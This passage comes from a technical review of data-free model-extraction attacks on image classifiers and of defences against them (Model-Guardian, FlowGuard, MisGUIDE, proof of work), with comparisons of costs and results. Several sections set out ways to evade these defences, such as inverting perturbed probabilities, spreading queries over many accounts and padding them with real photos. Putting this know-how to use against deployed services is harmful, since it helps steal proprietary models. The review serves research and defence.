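With larger query budgets, CaBaGE did best on CIFAR-100 with soft labels. The clone reached 75.96% accuracy after 10 million queries, close to the victim's 77.52%, and its fidelity was 89.56%. The clone passed DisGUIDE's final accuracy of 69.47% after only 2.43 million queries. The reduction in queries on CIFAR-10 is less convincing. CaBaGE matched DisGUIDE's soft-label result after 16.04 million queries instead of 20 million, but both attacks cut their learning rates at 16 million, so DisGUIDE may have neared its own final accuracy at about the same point.

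### DiMEx: searching a diffusion model

DiMEx replaces the untrained generator with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a publicly available image generator that the attack leaves unchanged. This latent diffusion model starts from a block of random numbers, called the latent vector, removes noise from it in small steps, and decodes the result into a picture. Because the model was trained on a huge collection of images, even a random latent vector usually produces something like a photograph or a drawing, so the attacker's first query is already a structured image.

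The attacker searches for latent vectors whose images leave the victim unsure. If $z$ is a latent vector, $G(z)$ its image and $p_k$ the victim's probability for class $k$, the search maximises the entropy

$$H(z) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

The entropy is 0 when the victim assigns all the probability to one class, 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two classes, and 2.30 when it splits it evenly between ten. Since the victim's gradient is hidden, DiMEx uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the points tried so far. The Gaussian process predicts the entropy at every untried point and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. DiMEx then tries a point where the predicted entropy is high or the prediction is very uncertain.

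Bayesian optimisation works badly in thousands of dimensions, and this latent space has $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$. DiMEx therefore searches over a much shorter vector $\theta$ and converts it with a fixed random matrix $A$, so that $z = A\theta$. One step goes as follows:

1. The Gaussian process proposes a new $\theta$, and the matrix turns it into a latent vector $z$.
2. The attacker adds small random changes to $z$ to get a cloud of nearby vectors, and Stable Diffusion turns each into an image.
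3. The victim labels the images, and the attacker stores them for training the clone.
4. The entropy at $z$ updates the Gaussian process.

DiMEx trains the clone only after the query budget has run out, so the search never takes the clone's mistakes into account. The entropy has the same drawback as QEDG's harmony loss, since it is highest when the victim gives every class equal probability. A picture of a teapot might score well against a classifier of animals and vehicles without helping to locate the boundary between cats and dogs. DiMEx has no diversity loss to compensate for this.

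Thesia and Suthar trained ResNet-18 clones of ResNet-34 victims and measured how often the two agreed. The table shows this percentage after 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries. KnockoffNets used ImageNet photographs as its surrogate data. STL-10 contains larger photographs, 96 by 96 pixels, in ten classes.

| Task | DiMEx, soft labels | DiMEx, hard labels | DFME, hard labels | KnockoffNets, hard labels |
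|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 65.4 / 88.1 / 95.1 | 52.1 / 81.5 / 92.4 | 35.6 / 75.2 / 94.1 | 45.2 / 68.4 / 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.3 / 79.4 / 88.5 | 41.5 / 68.9 / 83.1 | 25.1 / 62.3 / 85.2 | 35.4 / 55.2 / 79.2 |
| GTSRB | 72.1 / 91.2 / 97.8 | 55.4 / 86.3 / 96.1 | 38.2 / 82.1 / 97.2 | 42.1 / 75.4 / 96.8 |
| STL-10 | 55.8 / 78.9 / 85.2 | 45.2 / 71.4 / 80.8 | 12.4 / 35.6 / 79.4 | 41.5 / 62.1 / 81.2 |
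| CIFAR-100 | 28.4 / 53.6 / 65.1 | 20.0 / 45.0 / 59.4 | 5.0 / 18.0 / 40.0 | 15.0 / 35.0 / 55.0 |

DiMEx leads everywhere at 2,000 queries, as expected if the cold start holds back the other generators. By 100,000 queries, DFME has overtaken it with hard labels on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. A plausible explanation is that DFME's generator keeps adapting to the clone, while DiMEx's search doesn't take the clone into account.

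I doubt the DFME figures. On CIFAR-10, 85.2% agreement after 100,000 hard-label queries is far better than anyone else has reported for that attack. Pei et al. got 12.35% accuracy from DFME with 250,000 queries, Zhang et al. got 37.91% with the same number, and Beetham et al. needed 20 million for 68.40%. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, but they are not usually fifty points apart. Thesia and Suthar's victim models started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may make them easier to copy, but DFME's original generator would have been updated only about 56 times in 100,000 queries. I would treat the other columns with caution too until someone repeats the experiment.

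The explanation of the hard-label results also has a gap. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so the entropy is zero for every image and the search has nothing to maximise. The attacker could use the mix of labels within each cloud instead, but the published algorithm doesn't. Without a usable signal, the search would only be trying scattered latent vectors, and DiMEx's early lead might come entirely from Stable Diffusion. Thesia and Suthar don't report a run with randomly drawn latent vectors, which would have tested this.

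### What a pretrained generator brings in

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* provides the strongest evidence that these attacks succeed mostly because of the generator, since its attack uses no search. The attacker gives Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, makes 200,000 images and shrinks them to the victim's input size. The clone trains first on these images with the class names as labels, then on the victim's outputs for some of them.

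On CIFAR-10, this clone was 80.6% accurate before the first query. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% with 5,000 hard labels and 87.86% with 200,000, compared with about 94% for the victim. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 60.51% with 150,000 queries. Soft labels were more effective, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 88.8% with 5,000 queries.

Calling the first 80.6% extraction would be misleading, because none of it came from the victim. The attacker built an ordinary classifier from public knowledge and then used the victim to improve it. An attacker who only wants to recognise cats and trucks therefore hardly needs a victim, but one preparing an attack on a particular classifier still does, because the copy can only learn to match that classifier's mistakes from its answers.

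Whether such attacks are data-free depends partly on the definition. The attacker collects no images, but the generator's developers collected a great many. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, give the example of 400 million captioned images from the internet, and argue that such a collection very probably covers the victim's training data if the two models have similar tasks. Beetham and colleagues did not consider DFMS-HL data-free because it used a few drawn shapes. By that standard, an attack that uses Stable Diffusion is much more clearly not data-free. DiMEx should therefore be compared with KnockoffNets, which also uses public images. At 2,000 queries with hard labels, DiMEx led KnockoffNets by 4 to 13 points, but at 100,000 KnockoffNets was slightly ahead on two of the five tasks.

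To write prompts, the attacker also has to know what the victim's classes mean. Ye and colleagues consider this reasonable because providers usually publish this information. They still expect the generated images to differ from the victim's data, and they discard images for which the victim's outputs are outliers.

### Medical and satellite images

Ye and colleagues' argument depends on the victim's task resembling the generator's. Web pictures include many cats but probably few ultrasound scans, so a generator trained on them may produce scans that lack the details needed for a diagnosis. Thesia and Suthar name medical and industrial imaging as fields where attackers lack public images, but they tested DiMEx on neither. Their most specialised victim classified traffic signs, which are common in ordinary photographs. Pei and colleagues and Rosenthal and colleagues did not test medical victims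 either.

In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack classifiers of somewhat more specialised images. Their attack also uses a pretrained diffusion model, but it improves the prompts automatically and doesn't need class names. They applied it to EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with classes such as annual crops, pasture and rivers. The attack starts from a seed image for each class, so it needs a little data of the right kind.

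The closest evidence for medical victims comes from an attack with real scans. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They considered ordinary photographs ill-suited to such a victim, so they drew 5,000 queries from 15,800 frames of public ultrasound videos. The victim returned hard labels. The clone also trained on the remaining frames, using labels guessed by an earlier clone and by a version of itself whose weights were a running average of its own.

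The best clone was 77.05% accurate, against 90.16% for the victim. Without the guessed labels, the same network reached 71.31%. All these figures are multiples of 1/122, which suggests a test set of 122 images, so the gain from the guessed labels amounts to seven images. The experiment weakens the case for data-free attacks on medical classifiers in one respect, because it shows that an attacker can sometimes download suitable scans. It also suggests that these victims are hard to clone, since even with 5,000 real ultrasound frames the clone was 13 points less accurate than the victim. Raj and colleagues did not try photographs or generated images on this victim, so the effect of replacing the scans with a diffusion model's images is still unmeasured.

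## Model-Guardian, FlowGuard and other defences against generated queries

The owner of a victim model sees every query before answering it, and data-free queries are conspicuous. An attack usually sends millions of them, and most of the images look unlike anything a customer would send. Attacks that estimate gradients also send many images along with near-copies of them.

Near-copies are the most specific sign of an attack. More than two thirds of MAZE's queries belong to groups of eleven almost identical images, and two sevenths of DFME's come in almost identical pairs. Two older detectors, PRADA and SEAT, compare a customer's queries with one another. PRADA tests whether the distances between them follow a normal distribution, as its designers expect of honest traffic, and SEAT counts pairs of similar images. However, the stronger attacks, DFMS-HL, Dual Students and DisGUIDE, send no near-copies,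 so a defence that relied on near-copies alone would miss them.

Most newer defences, including Model-Guardian, FlowGuard and MisGUIDE, check whether each image looks natural, though these three respond differently to a suspicious image. Some measures depend on the number of queries, including rate limits, Model-Guardian's rule for closing accounts, and a proof-of-work scheme that requires customers to do extra computation. The hybrid stateful ensemble also uses the order in which queries arrive.

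All these defences except a plain rate limit have to tell suspicious queries from ordinary ones, which *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarking, calls difficult in practice. In *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this problem by training the victim model to resist copying, without assuming anything about the attacker's queries.

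### How Model-Guardian recognises a generated image

*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from deepfake detection. Generators build an image by repeatedly enlarging a smaller one, and this up-sampling leaves faint unnatural traces, called artefacts, in the pixels. A detector trained directly on images tends to learn what one generator's images look like and miss another's. Model-Guardian therefore converts each image into a gradient before detection.

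The owner passes the image $x$ through a pretrained network $M$, adds up the network's outputs, and computes how the sum responds to each pixel value:

$$g = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_j M_j(x)$$

The result has the same dimensions as the image. Pixels that barely affect $M$ get values near zero, so most of the picture's content disappears, while the artefacts should remain. This works only if $M$ is sensitive to artefacts. The best choice in the tests was StyleGAN's discriminator, which had learned to tell real photographs of bedrooms from generated ones.

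Three classifiers then examine the gradient, and the service treats the image as malicious if any of them flags it. Each classifier was trained on 20,000 real and 20,000 generated images. The generated images came from DFME for the first classifier, the generative adversarial network ProGAN for the second, and the diffusion model ADM for the third.

Using gradients improved detection mainly for attacks the detector had not been trained on. With plain images, it found 97.4% of DFME's queries but only 56.9% of those from QUDA, an attack that uses a generator already trained on unrelated public images. With gradients, it found 98.4% and 91.7%, respectively. The average share of legitimate images wrongly flagged fell from 8.0% to 4.1%.

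### Deceptive answers and closed accounts

For a flagged image, the service adds the same constant $r$ to all $K$ class probabilities and rescales them to sum to one:

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k + r}{1 + Kr}, \qquad r = 0.5$$

If a victim with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the customer sees about 0.235 for that class and 0.085 for each of the others. The order of the classes stays the same, so an honest customer whose image triggers a false alarm still gets the right label. The service also counts flagged images. Once an account has sent 50,000 queries, the service closes it if more than half were flagged.

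Yang and colleagues tested this against seven attacks on ResNet-34 victims that return soft labels. On CIFAR-10, where the victim's accuracy was 95.54%, the clones did as follows:

| Attack | Queries flagged | Clone, no defence | Clone, deceptive answers only | Clone, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 91.5% | 35.18% | 15.88% | 10.63% |
| MAZE | 97.2% | 45.60% | 26.36% | 11.27% |
| DFME | 98.4% | 88.10% | 53.53% | 11.81% |
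| DFMS | 93.8% | 91.24% | 62.07% | 12.95% |
| Dual Students | 95.6% | 91.36% | 57.56% | 12.68% |
| DisGUIDE | 96.4% | 94.02% | 61.15% | 14.93% |
| QUDA | 91.7% | 86.94% | 53.03% | 13.72% |

With the full defence, no clone exceeded 10% accuracy on CIFAR-100 or 15% on ImageNet. (Several of the figures without a defence match earlier papers to the second decimal, so they are probably copied rather than new runs.)

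Most of the defence's effect comes from closing the account. After 50,000 queries, DFME has updated its generator only about 28 times, so its clone would be poor even if every answer were truthful. When the service kept the detector and the closing rule but answered truthfully, the clones reached 15.22% accuracy with DFME and 17.94% with DisGUIDE, only about three points more than with the full defence.

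One result is hard to reconcile with the rule for closing accounts. With a detector trained on plain images, the DisGUIDE clone reached 45.32% accuracy, although the detector flagged 76% of DisGUIDE's queries, enough to close the account after 50,000 queries. In Rosenthal and colleagues' tests with hard labels, DisGUIDE was still not far above guessing after five times as many queries. Either the account stayed open much longer than the rule allows, or the two experiments differed in some other setting.

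### What Model-Guardian costs customers, and how to get around it

Accuracy on honest queries stayed at 95.54%, but accuracy depends only on the top class. A customer who uses the probabilities, for example to decide which images need a human check, would see a probability of 0.235 instead of 0.91 for about one honest image in 25. False alarms at that rate would almost never close an honest account. The greater risk is to customers whose images all share an unusual feature, such as photographs enlarged by software that leaves similar artefacts.

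The deceptive answers are weak against an attacker who knows the formula. The constant is the same for every image, and a confident victim gives many classes probabilities close to zero. With ten classes and $r = 0.5$, the smallest value the attacker sees is therefore about $0.5/6 = 1/12$. If $m$ is that smallest value, then

$$r = \frac{m}{1-Km}, \qquad p_k = (1+Kr)\,p_k' - r,$$

which recovers the original probabilities except for rounding. An attacker can also ignore the probabilities and use only the top label, which never changes. DisGUIDE reached 87.93% from hard labels in its original experiments, far above the 61.15% it reached by taking the deceptive answers at face value. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *MODELGUARD*, found the same general weakness in earlier defences that alter probabilities, which could not stop attackers who adapted to them. The altered probabilities in their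 own defence held up better against such attackers, with less loss of usefulness for customers.

The closing rule has weaknesses too. An attacker with 20 million queries could divide them among about 400 accounts and abandon each one before it reached 50,000. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Model-Guardian cannot resist several accounts working together, though they expect the deceptive answers to keep hindering the clone. The attacker could also send slightly more than one ordinary photograph with each generated image, which would keep the flagged share below half at the measured detection and false-alarm rates. This would roughly double the number of queries, but the clone could also train on the truthful answers to the photographs.

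### FlowGuard: judging a query without knowing who sent it

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for classifiers that detect intrusions in power-grid network traffic. An attacker who copied such a classifier could test malicious traffic on the copy until some of it passed as harmless, then use that traffic on the real grid. These classifiers often return only "attack" or "benign", so there are no probabilities for a defence to alter. FlowGuard instead blocks suspicious queries before they reach the classifier. It judges each query separately, so an attacker can't evade it by spreading queries across accounts.

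The filter estimates how likely a query is under the distribution of legitimate data. During training, the owner pairs each real example with a block of random noise and teaches a network $f$ the velocity that would carry the noise to the example along a straight line. To score a query $x$, the filter follows these velocities backwards, from the query to a noise block $z_0$, and computes

$$\text{score}(x) = \log q(z_0) - \int_0^1 (\nabla \cdot f)(z_t, t)\, dt .$$

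Here $q$ is the density of normally distributed noise, so the first term measures how typical $z_0$ is of such noise. The integral adds up the divergence of the velocities along the path, which corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the query. FlowGuard blocks the query if the result falls below a threshold that the owner sets using legitimate examples.

Despite its purpose, FlowGuard has been tested only on images. The victim was a VGG-16 with 85.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and each test used 200 attack queries and 200 real images. In an example with ten queries and a threshold of 5,000, the five real images scored between 8,479 and 16,886, while the five from MAZE scored between −1,504 and −1,349. The table shows the share of attack queries each detector caught when the queries came from one client and when they were spread over 100. FDINet is an older detector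 that examines the victim's internal activations.

| Queries | FlowGuard | PRADA | FDINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE, one client | 96.5% | 84.0% | 54.5% |
| MAZE, 100 clients | 96.5% | 0% | 50.0% |
| DisGUIDE, one client | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |
| DisGUIDE, 100 clients | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Real images wrongly flagged | 17% | 0% | 53% |

FlowGuard would block one legitimate query in six, which is a high false-alarm rate. A lower threshold could have prevented most of these errors and still caught DisGUIDE's queries, because nearly all of them scored below every real image. MAZE's scores overlapped more with those of real images, so reducing false alarms would have meant missing more attacks.

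PRADA's collapse is weak evidence against it, because the experiment spread 200 queries over 100 clients, and two queries per client are too few for any test of a distribution. An attacker who spread 10 million queries over 100 accounts would still send 100,000 from each. The small number of queries may also make FlowGuard look better than it is. A single round of DisGUIDE uses 256 queries, so if these were the first 200 of an attack, they came from a generator that had barely started training and was still producing noise.

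The results for the older detectors also conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who tested whole batches of queries. With batches of 500, FDINet caught 98% of MAZE's batches and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones, while PRADA caught 22% and wrongly flagged 34%. In the FlowGuard paper, PRADA does well with a single client and FDINet does no better than chance on MAZE. The ranking of these detectors evidently depends on how the experimenters set them up, which is a reason to be cautious about either paper's claim to outperform them.

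Likelihood can also be unreliable. Schwarzer and colleagues mention earlier evidence that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 can give house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training images. House-number queries might therefore pass the filter, and such images are enough to train a partly accurate clone of a CIFAR-10 victim. On a power grid, a new kind of intrusion may also look unlike past traffic. The filter would then block it before it reached the intrusion detector, and the operator would have to investigate blocked traffic, including false alarms.

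### MisGUIDE: random answers to suspicious queries

Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, also test whether an image resembles the victim's data, but their service returns a random answer to a share of suspicious queries. A vision transformer, a type of network pretrained here on a large photograph collection, turns each image into a list of 1,024 features. For each class $c$, the owner computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of these features over the training images. A query with features $h$ is suspicious if

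$$\min_c\; (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

exceeds a threshold. This is a squared distance to the nearest class that gives less weight to directions in which the class itself varies a lot.

On CIFAR-10, with the defence set to give random answers to 70% of suspicious queries, the accuracy of the DFME clone fell from 88.4% to 22.5%. The accuracy of the DisGUIDE clone fell from 94.2% to 24.3% with soft labels and from 87.5% to 27.3% with hard labels. The hard-label result shows that a defence can work on a service that returns only labels, provided it changes the labels themselves.

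MisGUIDE causes customers to receive some wrong answers. The victim's accuracy on real test images fell from 95.5% to 91.8%, which would mean that the detector flagged about 6% of them. An older defence, Adaptive Misinformation, kept the clones' accuracy between 13% and 23% but lowered the victim's to 77.2%. Oddly, MisGUIDE also requires the owner to run a better classifier than the victim on every query, a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-10 with 98.1% accuracy.

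Repeating queries would weaken the defence if the service draws a new random answer each time. With soft labels, a truthful answer comes back unchanged, while two random lists of probabilities almost never match. If 30% of answers are truthful, an attacker would need about seven queries per image, on average, to see the same answer twice. The extra queries make the attack harder but do not stop it. The owner could make repetition useless by storing and reusing answers, or by making the random answer a fixed function of the image.

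### More natural images and the order of queries

A better generator makes queries harder to recognise by eye, but it doesn't necessarily remove the artefacts. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to pick out the synthetic images in their attack, and it found about half. They note that an attacker could compensate by generating more images. Model-Guardian did much better on pictures from six diffusion models, flagging an average of 97% of batches of 50, and 94% for Stable Diffusion v1. Shrinking the pictures to the victim's input size might erase some of the artefacts, so these results may not hold for real attacks.

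Thesia and Suthar designed the hybrid stateful ensemble to stop DiMEx, their own attack with Stable Diffusion images. PRADA lowered that attack's success rate only from 84.9% to 61.2%, which they attribute to the natural look of the queries. The ensemble makes two checks. The first compares the victim's label with those of several small models, each trained on part of the victim's data, and flags the query if too few agree. The second looks for a steady direction in successive queries, as if someone were searching for something. If $h_t$ is the victim's internal representation of the query at time $t$, and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ is the change from the previous one, the check averages

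$$\cos(v_t, v_{t-1}) = \frac{v_t^{\top}v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t-1}\rVert}$$

over the last few queries and flags the session if the average is too high.

Together, the two checks lowered DiMEx's success rate to 21.6%. The direction check alone lowered it to 41.2%, and the agreement check alone lowered it to 55.4%. Accuracy for honest users fell by 1.4%, and the time per query rose from 12.4 to 14.2 milliseconds.

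The explanation for the direction check is not quite right. Thesia and Suthar expect the cosine between consecutive changes to average near zero for honest customers, whose queries are independent. But consecutive changes share the representation $h_{t-1}$, with opposite signs. If the representations have total variance $\sigma^2$, the product $v_t^{\top}v_{t-1}$ averages $-\sigma^2$ and each change has an average squared length of $2\sigma^2$, so the cosine should be about $-0.5$. The same holds within each of DiMEx's clouds, because the attacker makes those images by adding independent random noise to one point. Only the jumps between clouds could show a steady direction, so the source of the measured effect is unclear. An attacker could probably hide any such direction by putting unrelated photographs between the queries or splitting the queries across accounts.

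### Making queries expensive with proof of work

An earlier defence, described in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), leaves the victim's predictions unchanged but makes each customer spend computing time on a puzzle before seeing them. The customer has to find a string of characters that, when added to a given text, produces a hash (a short digital fingerprint) starting with $k$ zero bits. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, but the service can check the solution by computing one hash.

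The difficulty of the puzzles depends on the privacy cost of a customer's queries, an estimate of how much the answers reveal about the training data. The owner calculates it by training many models on separate parts of the data, 50 for CIFAR-10, and having them vote on each query. Disagreement among the models raises the query's privacy cost. The puzzles become harder as a customer's total privacy cost moves away from what an honest customer would have accumulated with the same number of queries.

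The defence lengthened a 20-million-query DFME attack on CIFAR-10 from about four days (322,000 seconds) to 34 days (2.95 million seconds), but the clone still reached 87.15% accuracy. The attack took about five times as long on SVHN and about 19 times as long on MNIST. Honest customers waited up to twice as long as before.

The defence slowed DFME less than an attack that used real photographs. An attacker who sent 30,000 CIFAR-100 photographs to the CIFAR-10 victim needed 174 times as long as without the defence, or almost three extra seconds per query, compared with 0.13 for DFME. This is surprising, since generated images had the higher privacy cost. The published formula makes the waiting time grow exponentially with the excess privacy cost, which would have made DFME's later puzzles impossible to solve, so the experiment must have limited the difficulty somehow. The defence added about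 730 hours of computing to DFME's attack on the CIFAR-10 victim, and an attacker could divide that work among many machines.

Multiple accounts also weaken this defence, because each new account's total starts from zero. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest assessing each query separately instead, but leave this to future work. On CIFAR-10, a generated query had a privacy cost only about 28% higher than an honest user's query, so separate assessment would have to rely on a small difference.

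A simple rate limit has the same weakness. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* suggests that owners set their limits with MetaDFME in mind, since it makes a decent clone with 2 million queries. But the paper warns that attackers can easily spread their queries over several accounts. An attacker with 100 accounts would need to send only 20,000 queries from each.

### Attackers who know the defence

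Few tests have used attackers who know about the defence, and none of those used generated queries designed to evade it. Dziedzic and colleagues tried attackers who chose real images with a low privacy cost. One attacker estimated this cost from the uncertainty of predictions, which usually made the clone worse. Another knew the exact cost but gained little, because real images of the right kind all had about the same privacy cost. They argue that an attacker could not keep the cost low with generated images, but they did not test this by training a generator to do it.

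Gurve and colleagues tested MisGUIDE against several attacks designed to cope with altered answers, including one that uses only the top label. The clones reached between 13.6% and 17.5% accuracy. All these attacks queried the victim with existing photographs, as KnockoffNets does, so the test provides little evidence of how MisGUIDE would perform against a generator that learns to produce images the detector accepts as natural.

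The papers on Model-Guardian and the hybrid stateful ensemble report no tests against an attacker who adapts to the defence, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave such tests of FlowGuard to future work. They acknowledge that an attacker could train the generator to make images to which FlowGuard's filter assigns a high likelihood. The attacker would not need access to the filter. DFMS-HL already uses a discriminator to keep its images similar to a set of photographs or drawings, and a discriminator trained on public photographs could serve the same purpose. Natural-looking images might be less useful for finding the clone's mistakes, however, and nobody has measured how much accuracy the clone would lose.

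All these defences also require the attacker to reach the victim through a service that the owner controls. When a company ships its classifier inside a device, the attacker can query it offline, where no service counts the queries or closes the account. The company could put a filter such as FlowGuard on the device as well, but an attacker who controls the hardware may be able to bypass it, or test images against it until they pass. A watermark, a hidden pattern of behaviour that a clone inherits from the victim, works without such a service, but it only helps the owner prove a theft afterwards. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* points out that a watermark also does not stop an attacker who keeps the clone private and uses it to prepare attacks on the original.

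## The cases compared: data saved and queries paid

An attacker who faces none of these defences still has to pay for the queries, and can often get a similar classifier in another way. The table lists the main CIFAR-10 results. Rows that share a letter are comparable because the attackers used no photographs, received the same kind of answer, made the same number of queries and attacked ResNet-34 victims of almost equal accuracy. Rows without a letter have no close counterpart.

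| Attack | Answers | Data or pretrained models used | Queries | Clone's accuracy | Victim's accuracy | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | soft | none | 20 million | 88.1% | 95.5% | A |
| DFMS-SL | soft | drawn shapes | 20 million | 91.24% | 95.59% | A |
| Dual Students | soft | none | 20 million | 91.34% | 95.5% | A |
| DisGUIDE | soft | none | 20 million | 94.02% | 95.54% | A |
| DFMS-SL | soft | photographs (40 CIFAR-100 classes) | 20 million | 93.96% | 95.59% | |
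| MEGEX | soft, with gradients | none | 20 million | 92.3% | 95.5% | |
| MAZE | soft | none | 30 million | 89.85% | 92.26% | |
| DiMEx | soft | Stable Diffusion | 100,000 | 88.5% (agreement) | – | |
| DFMS-HL | hard | drawn shapes | 8 million | 84.51% | 95.59% | B |
| DisGUIDE | hard | none | 8 million | 87.93% | 95.54% | B |
| DFME | hard | none | 20 million | 68.40% | 95.5% | C |
| Dual Students | hard | none | 20 million | 78.72% | 95.5% | C |
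| DFMS-HL | hard | photographs (40 CIFAR-100 classes) | 8 million | 92.06% | 95.59% | |
| MetaDFME | hard | none | 10 million | 85.24% | 95.55% | |
| ZSDB3KD | hard | none | about 4 billion | 59.46% | 79.30% | |
| CaBaGE | hard | none | 250,000 | 26.03% | 93.85% | |
| QEDG | hard | none | 30,000 | 43.86% | – | |
| Prompts with class names | hard | Stable Diffusion | 200,000 | 87.86% | about 94% | |

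DisGUIDE leads group A by 2.7 points. The order of the other three is less certain because DFME reached only 80.6% when Miura and colleagues reran it, and the DFMS and Dual Students results have no error margins.

A comparison between groups is also safe if one attacker did better with fewer queries and no extra information. With hard labels, DisGUIDE used 8 million queries to train a clone nine points more accurate than the one Dual Students trained with 20 million. The DisGUIDE clone's accuracy was also within 0.2 points of the DFME clone's, although DFME had soft labels and used two and a half times as many queries.

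With small query budgets, QEDG's clone was 18 points more accurate than CaBaGE's and used about an eighth of the queries, but each figure comes from the attack's own paper. IDEAL also did better with 50,000 queries in one of these papers than with 250,000 in the other. Differences in experimental setup therefore probably explain part of the gap between QEDG and CaBaGE.

### Why so few results can be compared

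Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary much more between papers than the test images do, and are a bigger obstacle to comparing results. Of the 47 papers on stealing image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 38 attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 45 used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's data (four kinds), the victim's answers (three kinds) and whether the clone has the victim's architecture. They consider a comparison fair only within one of the 24 resulting combinations. The largest combination contains at most 11 papers, and six contain none. Papers also leave out details that affect the result. Only seven of the 47 state explicitly whether the victim started from pretrained weights. A victim that did could be easier to copy if the clone started from the same weights.

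Even two attacks in the same combination may not be comparable, because the review uses a broad definition of "data-free".

### Two meanings of "data-free"

Oliynyk and colleagues found the term "data-free" used in two senses. In the strict sense, the attacker uses no real data at any stage. In the looser sense, the attacker trains the clone without real data but may have used real images to train the generator.

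MAZE, DFME, Dual Students, DisGUIDE, MetaDFME, QEDG and CaBaGE are data-free in both senses. DFMS with photographs and the attacks that use Stable Diffusion are data-free only in the looser sense. Sanyal and colleagues call DFMS data-free while describing public, "potentially unrelated" datasets as a "weak image prior". Using drawn shapes is a borderline case.

The review adopts the looser definition, while acknowledging that an attacker who needs photographs to train a generator is in the same position as one who sends the photographs to the victim directly. Its classification would still put DFMS-HL's 92.06% beside DisGUIDE's 87.93%, as if the attackers had started with the same resources. The strict definition is more useful for comparing data saved with queries used, because the looser one counts data as saved even when the attacker has already used it to train the generator.

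### Four hundred queries per training image

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an attacker who makes 20 million queries uses 400 per training image. Oliynyk and colleagues found that data-free attacks need more than 100 queries per training image on average, which they interpret as the number needed to replace what the victim model learned from one image.

The tasks behind that average differ widely. DFME copied the SVHN classifier almost perfectly with 2 million queries, about 27 for each of the 73,257 training images. The ratio also depends on the query budget the researchers chose, which may be more than the attack needed. DisGUIDE passed DFME's 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 3.13 million queries, or 63 per training image.

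The clone gets a similar amount of training to an ordinary classifier, so the ratio doesn't measure a difference in training either. A classifier trained for 200 passes over CIFAR-10 processes 10 million images, counting repeats, while DFME trains its clone on about 14 million generated images, once each. The attacker needs a new image each time, whereas the victim's owner could reuse the old ones.

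### What 20 million queries cost

Rosenthal and colleagues write in the DisGUIDE paper that 20 million queries could cost up to $100,000, or half a cent each, which "defeats the purpose of model stealing". For the price, they cite *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), an early demonstration of extraction from commercial services. Amazon's price in that paper was $0.0001 per prediction, so 20 million queries would cost $2,000, a fiftieth of the DisGUIDE figure. The words "up to" may refer to a more expensive service. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked BigML, where users could charge others for predictions from their models.

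Prices for label detection, a service that names the things in a customer's picture, are a better guide to the price of image classification than either figure. The Amazon models in the 2016 experiments were much simpler than image classifiers, and copying one took at most 1,485 queries, or 15 cents. For label detection, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, as of July 2026, lists $1 per thousand images for the first million in a month, $0.80 per thousand for the next 4 million and $0.60 per thousand for the next 30 million. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, from September 2025, lists $1.50 per thousand images up to 5 million a month and $1 per thousand after that, with the first thousand free.

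Both companies also limit how fast a customer can send images. Google Cloud allows 1,800 label-detection images per minute by default. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* lists default limits of 50 or 100 calls per second for most image operations in Northern Virginia. The table assumes a limit of 50 calls per second and an attacker who makes all the queries in one month.

| Queries | Price, AWS | Price, Google | Time, AWS | Time, Google |
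|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1,800 | $3,000 | 11 hours | 19 hours |
| 8 million | $6,000 | $10,500 | 1.9 days | 3.1 days |
| 20 million | $13,200 | $22,500 | 4.6 days | 7.7 days |

At these prices, 20 million queries cost between an eighth and a quarter of the $100,000 given in the DisGUIDE paper. A company could afford that, and the default rate limits would delay the attack by only about a week. An attacker could also ask for a higher limit or divide the queries among several Google Cloud projects, each of which has its own quota. But in some other regions, AWS allows only 5 calls per second for some image operations, so 20 million queries would take 46 days.

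ZSDB3KD uses 4 billion queries, far more than the other methods. Those queries would cost more than $1 million at AWS and take over four years at Google's default rate, and the resulting clone has 59.46% accuracy.

These prices are for general-purpose services that choose from a large vocabulary of labels, whereas the victims in the experiments have ten or a hundred fixed classes. A company's own classifier is a closer match, and AWS charges the owner of a custom model $4 per hour of inference. In one of AWS's examples, 440,000 images take about 44 hours of inference, or about 10,000 images per hour. At that speed, 20 million queries would take 2,000 inference hours and cost the owner $8,000. The owner would then decide how much to charge customers.

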